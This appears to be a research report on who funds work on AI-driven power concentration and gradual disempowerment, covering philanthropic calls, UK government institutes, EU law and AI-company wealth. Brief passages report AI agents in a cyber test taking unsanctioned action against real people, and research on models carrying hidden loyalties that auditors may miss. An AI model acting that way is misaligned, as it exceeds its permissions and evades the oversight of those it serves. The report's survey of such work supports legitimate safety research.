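Longview's call had twelve priority areas. Several match the work of the nonprofits that study coups, including hidden loyalties in AI models, law-following AI, company policies and oversight of governments' AI. Others covered autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, tools for citizens, building data centers in democracies, and monitoring secret dealings between AI companies and governments. The remaining areas were basic research, political economy and field-building.

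Longview required applicants to focus on AI-enabled power concentration "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". It also ruled out partisan projects, preferred results within months, and asked applicants to plan for much more capable AI than exists today.

Longview addresses gradual disempowerment mainly through political economy. It lists workers' falling share of income, mass unemployment, and governments that get their income from AI and no longer depend on their citizens, but chiefly as conditions that make despotism more likely. An economist who thinks that everyone, including the elite, might lose influence could have applied, but would have had to explain how the project would stop a small group from taking control.

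Longview also offered career funding, typically for about three months. A professor could use it to give up teaching a course, and a former official or journalist could use it to move into the field. This partly addresses the complaint at the San Diego workshop that it was nobody's job to think about economics and politics after AGI, though three months is usually only enough time to plan a research program, not to carry it out. Longview can't make grants to individuals in China, which would rule out a student at Peking University, where Tianyi Alex Qiu was working when he published the lock-in study.

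Longview doesn't appear to have announced any awards from the call, but it may have made some, since it planned to assess proposals as they arrived and doesn't publish all its giving. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the private fund of that name supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, and Longview shares the report on those grants with potential donors of more than $100,000.

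### The Future of Life Institute's thirteen projects

The Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million in an earlier grant round, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which had review dates in July and October 2024. The institute chose 13 projects. This is probably the $4 million round that 80,000 Hours described in September 2025 as the only public one that it knew of.

The actual total is harder to establish because the institute lists each sum in a separate grant record, titled with the recipient's name. The largest known grant, $1,661,750, went to the *OpenMined Foundation*. Four others, all from July 2025, went to *CalMatters* ($350,000), the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* ($315,975), the *Institute for Security and Technology* ($242,981) and *Formation Research* ($80,300). The five grants total $2,651,006, of which OpenMined received 63%.

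The institute had expected to give each project $100,000 to $500,000. If the other eight grants fell within that range, the total would be between about $3.5 million and $6.7 million, so the institute may have given more than it originally offered. This estimate is rough because two of the five known grants fell outside the range.

OpenMined is building a system that would let news organizations and other data owners keep their material on their own computers and charge AI companies for each query. The Institute for Security and Technology is working with the Institute for Law & AI on how American agencies should weigh national security when they enforce competition law against AI companies. Mila, the Montreal AI institute, is simulating online discussions to test defenses against AI manipulation. Another team is developing an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian. The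 index covers mature democracies as well as dictatorships.

The journalism projects may be the most useful for studying structural risk. CalMatters, a California newsroom, is working with The Markup to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. In October 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced *The AI Power Trip*, a year-long series on how AI developers are gaining control over government, information, energy and the military. These grants pay people outside the AI companies to investigate the companies' political influence, which the research agenda of Anthropic's institute leaves out.

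The Future of Life Institute's call was broader than its title. In it, the institute warned of a future with no human in charge and suggested studying how people could keep their agency "in a world of unvalued labour". But none of the nine projects it describes publicly is about workers or income. Formation Research came closest, with a plan to forecast how society might become locked in, but Alfie Lamerton has since shifted the organization's focus to secret loyalties.

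This is weak evidence that the institute preferred other subjects. Applications closed on October 31, 2024, three months before the gradual disempowerment paper came out, so no applicant could have cited it. The institute also supported work on sharing income from AI through Windfall Trust, which began as an institute project.

### How Jaan Tallinn came to fund the Prague group

The clearest publicly documented funding for people behind the 2025 paper comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds in which invited evaluators advise him. In 2025, they recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share at about $29 million.

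Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization. An evaluator might value the first $100,000 for a small research group very highly, but the next $100,000 much less, because the group would already have hired the person it needed. Tallinn then decides how much to defer to each evaluator, and software combines their estimates. The evaluators don't have to agree, so a few who strongly favor an organization can get it funded even if the others would not fund it.

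This seems to have happened with Jan Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague. The fund divided its evaluators into a six-person Main Track and two three-person tracks, Freedom and Fairness. Of the $706,000 recommended for ACS, $689,000 came from the Freedom Track and $17,000 from the Main Track. The Fairness evaluators, who included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, recommended nothing for the group.

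Several other organizations that work on structural risk or build relevant tools also received recommendations for general support.

| Organization | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depends on matching gifts |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| Metaculus | $750,000 | None |
| ACS, Prague | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | None |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $149,000 | None |
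| Forethought | $103,000 | None |

These six recommendations come to $2.66 million, or about 8% of the round. This total overstates the funding for structural risk, because general support also pays for an organization's other work. For example, GovAI can spend the money on chemical weapons policy, and ACS can spend it on mathematical theory.

The last column shows matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The matching rate varies between organizations. If he promised $1 for each outside dollar, GovAI would have to raise $696,000 to collect its full pledge. At $3, it would have to raise $232,000. The fund hopes matching will make organizations less dependent on its own rounds. That dependence is a concern because Tallinn and other large funders may have much of their wealth in AI, as Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

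The fund created the Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024. In *S-Process Tracks*, it explains that American politics tends to associate each value with one side, so a committee seeking consensus might neglect both. Freedom evaluators look especially for ways to prevent "concentrations of authority" in governments or companies. In 2025 they recommended $13.99 million, above the $2–4 million the fund had planned for them.

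Most of that money probably didn't go to work against power concentration. Evaluators on any track could support any eligible applicant, and the Freedom Track's largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for its work on misaligned superintelligence. Applications that applicants had marked as being about freedom alone received only $1.11 million from all tracks combined. Another $10.71 million went to applications marked for both freedom and fairness.

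For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, plus $2–4 million for the Freedom Track. It expected to announce the main results in September, but none seem to be public yet.

It also planned a separate $2–4 million round on human enhancement, partly hoping that people with improved minds and bodies could keep pace with AI economically. Success would undermine the disempowerment argument's premise that AI becomes the more competitive choice, but no medical treatment seems likely to improve people as fast as computing is getting cheaper.

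### Other funders concerned with catastrophic risk

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given much more to AI safety than most of these funders, but its open call on AI governance did not mention structural risk by name. The call, which closed on January 25, 2026, covered technical governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Its *Request for Proposals* gives deliberate misuse of AI and loss of control over it as two examples of catastrophe. These are close to the two familiar categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found too narrow in 2019.

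A study of gradual disempowerment could still have qualified as strategic analysis, which included research on different ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Coefficient has since moved staff away from the call so they can look for neglected problems themselves. It may therefore fund more work on structural risk without announcing a program for it.

Coefficient's older grants are hard to classify for the same reason as Tallinn's. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave GovAI $2,995,207 in general support in February 2025 and the University of Oxford $5,423,018 for its AI governance initiative. It also helped pay for talkie, the model David Duvenaud helped build, which is trained on old text. This may be its most directly useful grant for studying gradual disempowerment, though the model has many other uses.

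When adding up funding for work on concentrated power, the purpose of a grant matters more than the recipient. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined to work on secure ways of evaluating advanced AI models. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenMined less than a sixth as much, to help data owners gain more bargaining power over AI companies. Counting both grants would greatly inflate the total.

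Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offer about $10 million, through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for work on how countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea can stay influential when the United States and China dominate AI. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on October 23, 2026, and Astralis promised final decisions within eight weeks.

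Astralis wants middle powers to help two leading powers coordinate, so the projects could bear on whether a truce between those two would leave governments free to look after their citizens. But a country's leverage doesn't guarantee that its citizens have any. A government could use its place in the chip supply chain to bargain abroad while replacing its staff with AI at home. Under the rule used here, the program is adjacent.

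The call for proposals closest to gradual disempowerment comes from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports new technologies. One area of its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which closed on October 31, 2026, is "Human Empowerment". The institute asks when human control improves results, when people should keep it even if results suffer, and when giving it up would be irreversible. It also wants ways to detect "hollow oversight", in which people appear to supervise an AI but control very little. An insurance manager who receives more AI-drafted decisions than she can read would be an example.

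Foresight is concerned that people could lose the benefits of AI by insisting on checks that add nothing, and it doesn't assume that more human control is always better. This makes the program more useful to researchers, because a study could find that some kinds of oversight aren't worth keeping.

The grants are small, typically $30,000 to $100,000 in the wider call, and Human Empowerment projects get less than most. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work in person at its centers in San Francisco or Berlin. Tallinn also funds Foresight itself, with a recommended grant of $175,000 in 2025.

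In their lock-in study, Qiu and colleagues thanked the Cooperative AI Foundation and Foresight among their supporters, so both have already funded some of the field's most concrete research, whether or not they called it structural AI risk.

### Humanity AI and the public-interest foundations

Ten foundations formed Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years. They are Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard and the Siegel Family Endowment. Earlier in 2026, Humanity AI announced $8 million for its first 12 recipients, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

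Ten organizations received $500,000 each:

- AI Now Institute, Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and TechEquity, which study or challenge the technology industry.
- Center for Democracy and Technology, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice and Student Defense, which work on rights or education.
- Partnership on AI and the Council on Foreign Relations, which bring experts together on AI policy.
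- Pulitzer Center and Kinfolk Tech, which work on journalism and on art and public memory.

The other $3 million is for AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. With help from the Digital Public Library of America, the project will bring people together in libraries across the United States to discuss how communities can influence the way AI is made and used.

None of these grants has gradual disempowerment as its stated purpose, but AI Civics addresses a closely related question. Like the citizens' assemblies that Aviv Ovadya's foundation promotes, it is adjacent work that companies and governments could easily ignore. DAIR, founded by Timnit Gebru, received $500,000 to help communities build "grassroots knowledge and power", which also concerns people's influence over technology.

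On September 10, 2026, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for proposals from American nonprofits. Projects had to be in education, labor or culture, and the affected communities had to set the goals. For example, a group of nurses could apply for money to negotiate rules for scheduling software or to resist its use. Applications closed on October 21.

Ford had been separately funding research on power in the technology industry. In November 2025, it approved a $367,500 grant to AI Now that ran until October 2026. Ford describes the grant as "General support for research on diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power" in that industry.

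Ford is changing its priorities, which could bring it closer to funding research on structural risk. Pollard (2026) reports in *The Ford Foundation ... will throw more weight behind democracy* that its president, Heather Gerken, wants to counter autocracy and inequality. The foundation sees the two as reinforcing each other, much as profits and political influence do in the 2025 disempowerment paper. Even a small share of Ford's $18 billion endowment would be a large sum for this field. But none of its seven new programs is named for technology, and it won't give details until 2027.

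### Announced, allocated and paid

Press releases tend to combine money that a foundation has offered with money it has promised to a particular recipient. The table below separates both from money the foundation has paid.

| Program | Announced as available | Allocated to recipients | Known to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, power concentration | Up to $4 million | 13 projects, with $2.65 million in the five known grants | Not reported |
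| Survival and Flourishing Fund 2025, all causes | $10–20 million | $34.33 million recommended, including $9.71 million in matching pledges | About $6.7 million by the announcement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund 2026, Freedom Track | $2–4 million | No results found | None reported |
| Longview, extreme power concentration | No total given | No awards found | None reported |
| Astralis and Macroscopic, middle powers | About $10 million | Final decisions due by December 18, 2026 | None reported |
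| Foresight, Human Empowerment | No total given | Decisions due around the end of January 2027 | None reported |
| Humanity AI, first grants | $8 million | $8 million to 12 organizations | Not reported |
| Humanity AI, open call | $10 million | Applications closed October 21, 2026 | None reported |
| Ford, grant to AI Now | Not a public call | $367,500 | Not reported |

Column totals would be misleading because the largest row covers all of Tallinn's causes, including biosecurity, and the Humanity AI rows include much that has little to do with structural risk. The payments column is nearly empty because foundations usually announce a grant when they approve it and say little when the money arrives.

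### Two lists with no recipient in common

None of Humanity AI's first recipients appears among the Future of Life Institute's publicly named projects or on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list of more than 80 recommendations. Funders within the catastrophic-risk group, however, share several recipients. The Future of Life Institute and Tallinn both funded the Center for AI Safety, while the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy both funded OpenMined and the Institute for Security and Technology.

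Both groups pay for journalism about AI, so subject alone doesn't explain the separation. Humanity AI supports the Pulitzer Center, Tallinn's evaluators recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center, and the Future of Life Institute funds CalMatters and the Bulletin. AI Now's research on concentrated power in the industry also seems close to what the Bulletin is investigating.

Eligibility rules partly explain which groups each foundation funds. ACS in Prague and Forethought in Oxford couldn't apply to Humanity AI's open call, which is limited to American nonprofits. Longview excluded work on existing inequalities, so many of Humanity AI's recipients would have found it hard to get funding there. The Future of Life Institute discouraged proposals that dismissed the rapid growth of AI's abilities or merely strengthened existing ways of limiting corporate power. A proposal to use ordinary antitrust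 enforcement against an AI monopoly would therefore have been at a disadvantage, even if enforcement was the best remedy.

The two sides have a few connections. The Packard Foundation, one of Humanity AI's founders, has given $450,000 in two grants for international meetings of scientists on AI safety, as it records in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Partnership on AI, a Humanity AI recipient, ran its July 2026 scenario exercise with Windfall Trust. Tallinn, on the other side, tried to connect the two through his Fairness Track, but its evaluators recommended $1.8 million, slightly below the $2–4 million planned.

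### Do funders prefer power concentration?

Going by the calls for proposals, Longview and the Future of Life Institute each ran a whole program on power concentration, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has a track for it. Part of one area in Longview's call covers gradual disempowerment, as does a set of small grants at Foresight.

Tallinn's 2025 round went against the pattern in the calls. His evaluators recommended almost seven times as much for ACS, which is known for gradual disempowerment, as for Forethought, the best-known group working on AI-enabled coups. They may have thought Forethought needed less because it has raised far more from other donors. Comparing two organizations in one round isn't enough to outweigh the pattern, but it shows that a group like ACS can win substantial support when funders pay for people instead of a stated topic.

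Funders may also receive few good proposals on gradual disempowerment, since only a handful of academics study it. They would then make few grants even if they were interested in the subject. Funding can increase the number of proposals over time, because an economist is more likely to write one if a funder is accepting them.

The preference may have a more practical reason, since Longview's criteria include a specific mechanism and useful results within months. A team can hide a loyalty in an AI model and find out fairly quickly whether auditors detect it, but a study of whether voters are losing influence could take years and still leave the cause uncertain.

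But some research on gradual disempowerment could meet that standard. A researcher could insert mistakes into an AI system's recommendations to a benefits office about invented applicants, and count how many of the mistakes the staff corrected. With the office's cooperation, this might take a few weeks and cost less than many of Longview's grants. Like an experiment on hidden loyalties, it would measure one small part of the problem.

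Longview could help distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of applicants by publishing how many proposals it received and funded in each of its twelve areas.

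## What do governments fund or study themselves?

Governments hold tax, payroll and benefit records that could show whether a country's institutions are becoming less dependent on people. Researchers funded by foundations often struggle to get access to these records. Britain has the most relevant public programs, at a safety institute, a new economics institute and an agency that funds high-risk research. Most of the money goes to making AI systems safe and secure, and much less goes to studying how they change society.

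### Twenty grants for "systemic" safety

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, mainly tests advanced models, often before companies release them. It puts its budget at £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024, ministers offered up to £8.5 million for research on how society could adapt to AI, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. The institute called the subject "systemic AI safety", meaning the safety of the hospitals, markets and other systems that use AI, whereas EU law ties "systemic risk" to the most capable models.

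Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants at £4 million. More than 300 teams applied, and the AI Security Institute chose 20 in April 2025, according to its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Each could receive up to £200,000, so the grants total at most £4 million. There seems to have been no second round for the remaining £4.5 million.

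Several projects deal with people handing decisions to AI. A team at Ulster University studies AI agents in judicial decision-making, which bears on whether human judges would keep their work. Researchers at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin study AI in the public sector, and Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London studies how workplaces can counter systemic risks. Carl Macrae of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. The public learned from an inquiry of that kind that Uber's engineers had switched off their car's emergency brake.

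Others, such as a project on AI that works out a photo's location, have little to do with structural risk. Judging by their titles, none of the 20 projects is core work. The call opened in October 2024, before the gradual disempowerment paper came out.

The institute expected findings within 12 months, by spring 2026. No joint account of the results seems to be public, although individual teams may have published papers. One-year seed grants can pay for interviews in a few courts or councils, but not for the research needed to show whether officials are slowly losing control over decisions.

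The institute funds alignment research on a much larger scale. By February 2026, its Alignment Project had raised £27 million with outside partners, almost seven times the maximum possible cost of the 20 systemic grants, and had chosen its first 60 projects.

### What the institute studies itself

In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed "societal resilience" as a new activity, covering subjects such as widespread overreliance on AI and threats to economic stability from changes in the labor market. By July the institute had a team for this work, with four priorities: dependence on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud, and instability in financial markets. The team also offered outside researchers funding to study these subjects through a Challenge Fund.

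The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* explains that the team prioritizes serious harms that current or near-term AI could cause and that are feasible to track and reduce. Gradual disempowerment does badly on these criteria because nobody has a measure of it or a tested remedy. The closest priority is dependence on AI for critical decisions, but the team mainly worries that the AI will fail, for instance while managing an energy grid. In the disempowerment argument, people lose their influence even if the AI works perfectly.

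The team's most useful study for this subject may be Stein's *How are AI agents used?*, which examined 177,436 tools created for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. It separates tools that read data, tools that analyze it and tools that act, for example by changing a file. Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage* reports that most of the tools were for software development and that use was shifting toward tools that act.

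An index of human influence would need to distinguish a tool that summarizes a benefits claim from one that rejects it, because only the second takes a decision away from staff. But the study draws on public collections of tools, so it would miss a system that a ministry built for itself.

The institute has also run some of the largest experiments on political persuasion. "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI", published in *Science* in December 2025, describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models less accurate.

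This is better evidence about opinions than anything in the WildChat study, because the researchers asked people what they thought before and after. It shows what a company or government could do if it tried to persuade people. It doesn't show that ordinary chatbots change opinions when nobody has told them to, or that the effects of many conversations build up over years.

It is hard to tell how much of this work continues. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists its posts up to October 26, 2026, and judging by their titles, none since June 8 is about effects on society. Most of the later posts concern hacking, model testing or biology, and several deal with the institute's own accident, in which AI agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute still lists societal resilience among its research areas, and in May it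 announced joint research on the subject with Microsoft, so the team probably still exists.

In October, the Chancellor announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The stated purposes are testing, research and technical standards, and none of the money is earmarked for societal work. The institute's new leaders, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, will decide how to divide it. They were directors by the end of November, when they wrote to the prime minister.

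### An institute for the economics of AI

Research on jobs has moved to the AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the science department set up in June 2026. Its chair is Simon Johnson, Acemoglu's co-author on *Power and Progress*. The institute took over the government's Future of Work Unit, which had worked with the AI Security Institute on a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common tasks for a representative sample of British workers.

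The UK government's research plan for the institute, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), comes closer to addressing structural risk than anything else a government has published on AI and the economy. It covers how AI changes the division of income between workers and owners, whether profits are concentrating in fewer firms, and what could happen to public finances. The institute also wants scenarios that differ in how the economy adjusts, which Korinek and Restrepo disagree about, and not just in how fast it adjusts.

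The AI Economics Institute's main advantage is data. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share information on how they use AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). LinkedIn provides data on skills and hiring. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to share insights about how people in Britain use their products, though "insights" could mean much less than raw records. The institute is also exploring what data it could get from the tax authority (HMRC) and the national statistics office.

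With these records, the institute might settle questions that American researchers have had to approach indirectly. Tsyvinski, for example, inferred companies' exposure to AI from their share prices. By combining payroll records with companies' own reports of their AI use, the institute could check whether a firm that adopted agents hired fewer graduates, and whether the graduates it didn't hire found work elsewhere.

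The institute will study public finances but not politics, such as whether a government that collected less tax from its citizens' work would give them less attention. It could still calculate the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, one of the numbers needed for David Duvenaud's planned index.

The share of government revenue that comes from wages can fall without any visible fiscal trouble. Suppose the US government taxed all income at the same rate in the extreme scenario from Korinek's team. Its revenue in 2030 would be 32% higher than without AI, but the share from wages would have fallen from 60% to 45%. The budget would look healthy, even though the government would have less financial reason to look after workers.

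The Budget gave the institute another £23 million, according to a minister's answer of November 30 in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026). The £10 million a year that the Treasury announced in October for research on AI and jobs is probably part of the same money. Britain also plans to open the institute to cooperation with other G7 countries.

The United States had a similar idea but was less far along as of June 2026. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the three main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labor market. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), that plan and two bills in Congress would bring the work together in an AI Workforce Research Hub.

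### ARIA's bet on mathematical guarantees

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that may well fail. David Dalrymple designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI program. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2025 disempowerment paper, joined him as the program's technical specialist.

The program's original plan was to make AI prove that its actions are safe before anyone relies on them. For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit on the risk of a blackout. An AI would propose how to run the grid and supply a proof that its plan stays within the limit. Much simpler software would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

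This approach could help managers who can't read everything their agents produce, because checking a proof takes far less effort than checking thousands of decisions. It works only where people can define the outcome precisely enough for a proof, as engineers can with a blackout. Nobody has such a definition of a fair benefits decision.

Somebody also has to choose the limits, and part of Dalrymple's plan drew on political theory to study how groups could deliberate about acceptable risks. This part is closest to structural risk, because people who set the limits keep some control over systems they no longer operate. But a grid could meet every limit without any human staff, and its former engineers would have lost their leverage.

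A separate ARIA program, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million for helping AI agents negotiate and coordinate securely. It offers teams between £100,000 and £3 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and was still taking applications in autumn 2026. Seb Krier's proposal that personal agents bargain over noise or building work depends on secure negotiation. Such security would stop a builder's agent from faking a payment, but not from out-negotiating a neighbor's weaker agent. The program may be a poor fit for research on that second problem, because ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs* state that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage.

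### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the closest thing governments have to a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 independent experts from over 30 countries, and their scope did not include policy recommendations, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The AI Security Institute supplied most of the report's secretariat.

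The chapter on systemic risks covers labor markets and human autonomy. The experts expect AI to automate many cognitive tasks but report that economists disagree about the size of the effect. They found no clear change in total employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations. Later American data show much the same pattern.

On autonomy, they are mainly concerned with individuals, and discuss weaker critical thinking, excessive trust in AI's answers, and companion apps. One example comes from Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors there found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they did without it afterward. The study compared two periods and wasn't a randomized trial, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall. If the loss of skill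 is real, the clinics would find it harder to go back to working without AI, which is one way a temporary dependence could become lasting.

Loss of control has its own section under malfunctions, where it means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The January 2025 edition also described a "passive" version, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them, either because the systems are too fast or opaque or because people trust them. This is close to what Christiano described in 2019.

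The report has no section on gradual disempowerment, even though Duvenaud, Raymond Douglas and Atoosa Kasirzadeh contributed. It covers the parts separately, in the sections on jobs, autonomy and control, and so omits the claim that each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse. This is understandable in a review of evidence, because researchers have measured some of the parts but not how they interact. But an official who reads only this report could conclude that falling wages concern only the labor ministry and overreliance concerns only schools.

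### What EU law reaches

The EU's AI Act has two sets of duties that could slow a loss of human influence. One covers "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, access to public benefits, policing and the courts. Human overseers must be able to understand such a system well enough to override or stop it, and the organization using it must give them the training and authority to do so. Many public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

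The duties do more to protect people from bad decisions than to keep humans involved in making them. The Act sets no limit on how many decisions one overseer may handle, so a caseworker could have full authority to reject the AI's recommendations but no time to read most of them. An agency could also cut most of its staff and still comply fully.

The other set applies to companies that build the most capable models. Those that sign the code of practice must always assess four risks: weapons, hacking, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make important decisions. The persuasion experiments suggest that companies could test for harmful manipulation.

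An appendix to the code also lists risks to economic security and democratic processes, and concentration of power, as examples of systemic risks. Companies have to consider them, but can decide that they don't apply to a given model. That decision will often be correct, because no single model concentrates power in an economy. But it also means that nobody has a duty to assess the combined effect of many models from several companies.

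The European Commission does some of its own research. Its Joint Research Centre has surveyed workers across the EU about how far software monitors them and assigns their tasks. Repeating such a survey every few years could show whether people are losing control over their work, which most employment statistics cannot show.

### Where public and foundation money differ

The table compares the main questions for which a public program or a foundation grant is on record.

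| Question | Public money | Foundation money |
|---|---|---|
| Is income moving from workers to owners? | AI Economics Institute | Part of one area in Longview's call |
| Do people supervise AI or just approve its output? | Some of the 20 systemic grants | Foresight's small grants |
| Can a model hide a loyalty to one person? | Related tests of hidden behavior at the AI Security Institute | A priority in Longview's call |
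| How do AI companies influence politics? | None known | Future of Life Institute, Ford |
| Could a government use AI to escape its voters' control? | None known | Longview, Future of Life Institute |
| Is everyone losing influence at once? | None known under that name | Jaan Tallinn's support for the Prague group |

Governments can pay for things that most foundations can't, such as permanent staff, experiments with tens of thousands of people and secure access to tax records. They can also keep measuring for decades. Structural changes are slow, and most would not be visible before a foundation grant of 6 to 18 months ended.

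Foundations pay for research on questions that are awkward for a government. Ministers have little reason to fund research on how a future prime minister might use AI to ignore Parliament, although Britain's systemic grants do fund critical work on smaller matters, such as AI in public services. The AI Economics Institute is supposed to answer questions that arise from the government's priorities, and it will publish only "selected analysis". If it found that AI profits were making the Treasury less dependent on wage earners, ministers would learn of it first and could decide whether to make it public.

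## Can research paid for by AI wealth be independent?

A company that pays for research on its own effects may, like a government, be the first to see an unwelcome finding. AI companies and the people they have made rich are about to become very large funders. In June 2026, Anthropic promised $200 million for economic research, fifty times what the Future of Life Institute offered in its funding round on power concentration. Shares set aside for charity are worth hundreds of billions of dollars more, on paper.

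### The sums and their conditions

The $200 million is for an Economic Futures Research Fund. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that the fund will pay for research trials and for evaluations of public policies that Anthropic considers promising. The company gave few other details at the launch. On the same day, it published its own proposals for what to do if US unemployment, then 4.3%, reached 5%, 10% or an "unprecedented" level. The proposals for the worst case include a basic income and ways of sharing out company equity. The research the fund supports will therefore probably show more about how to protect people's incomes than about whether people keep any influence.

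In October, Anthropic announced a much larger Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5% of its shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) allows the board to add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a set baseline. If the baseline were the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic went public, the fund would start with $75 billion. After a 50% rise, it could hold 7% of a company worth $2.25 trillion, or about $158 billion. Anthropic would own the fund outright and could use it to support charities or pay people directly. The company rules out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts, but the fund could still pay for research that suits the company's lobbyists.

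Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Gamboa (2026) reported in late October, in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*, that the fund would still need stockholders' approval after the listing, and no vote seems to be on record. The founders can probably approve it by themselves, because a company they own has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic hadn't said who would run the fund or who would get the money.

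Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company says the fund and all the pledges total about 20% of its shares, or some $300 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board and holds 26% of its shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth about $500 billion. But OpenAI is now trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). At that valuation, the foundation's stake would be worth $325 billion.

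| Source of money | Size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Launched in June |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, $75 billion at the IPO price | Needs stockholder approval; no vote on record |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80% of their shares, $112 billion at the IPO price | Company listed |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of shares, $325 billion at the target valuation | Company not listed; IPO expected in the first half of 2027 |

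### Forty billion dollars a year

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a sum he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. He gave the estimate in a Semafor interview published on September 3, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The estimate comes from a model and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, which only Anthropic has done.

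The forecast looks plausible but a little high. Anthropic's pledges and the OpenAI Foundation's stake are worth about $625 billion at the prices above. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $31 billion here, so donors would have to give somewhat faster to reach $40 billion. More than half of the $625 billion is in OpenAI, and without it a 5% payout would be $15 billion.

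Most of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But if one dollar in a thousand went to structural risk, that would be $40 million a year, more than Jaan Tallinn's evaluators recommended for all causes in 2025.

### What happens when the share price falls?

Suppose a foundation owns Anthropic shares worth $1 billion at the offer price of $83. It spends 5% of their value each year and has already promised $20 million of that to existing grantees.

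| Share price | Value of shares | Yearly budget | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88.91 (close on November 20) | $1,071 million | $53.6 million | $33.6 million |
| $83 (offer price) | $1,000 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| $62.25 (down 25%) | $750 million | $37.5 million | $17.5 million |
| $41.50 (down 50%) | $500 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| $33.20 (down 60%) | $400 million | $20 million | Nothing |

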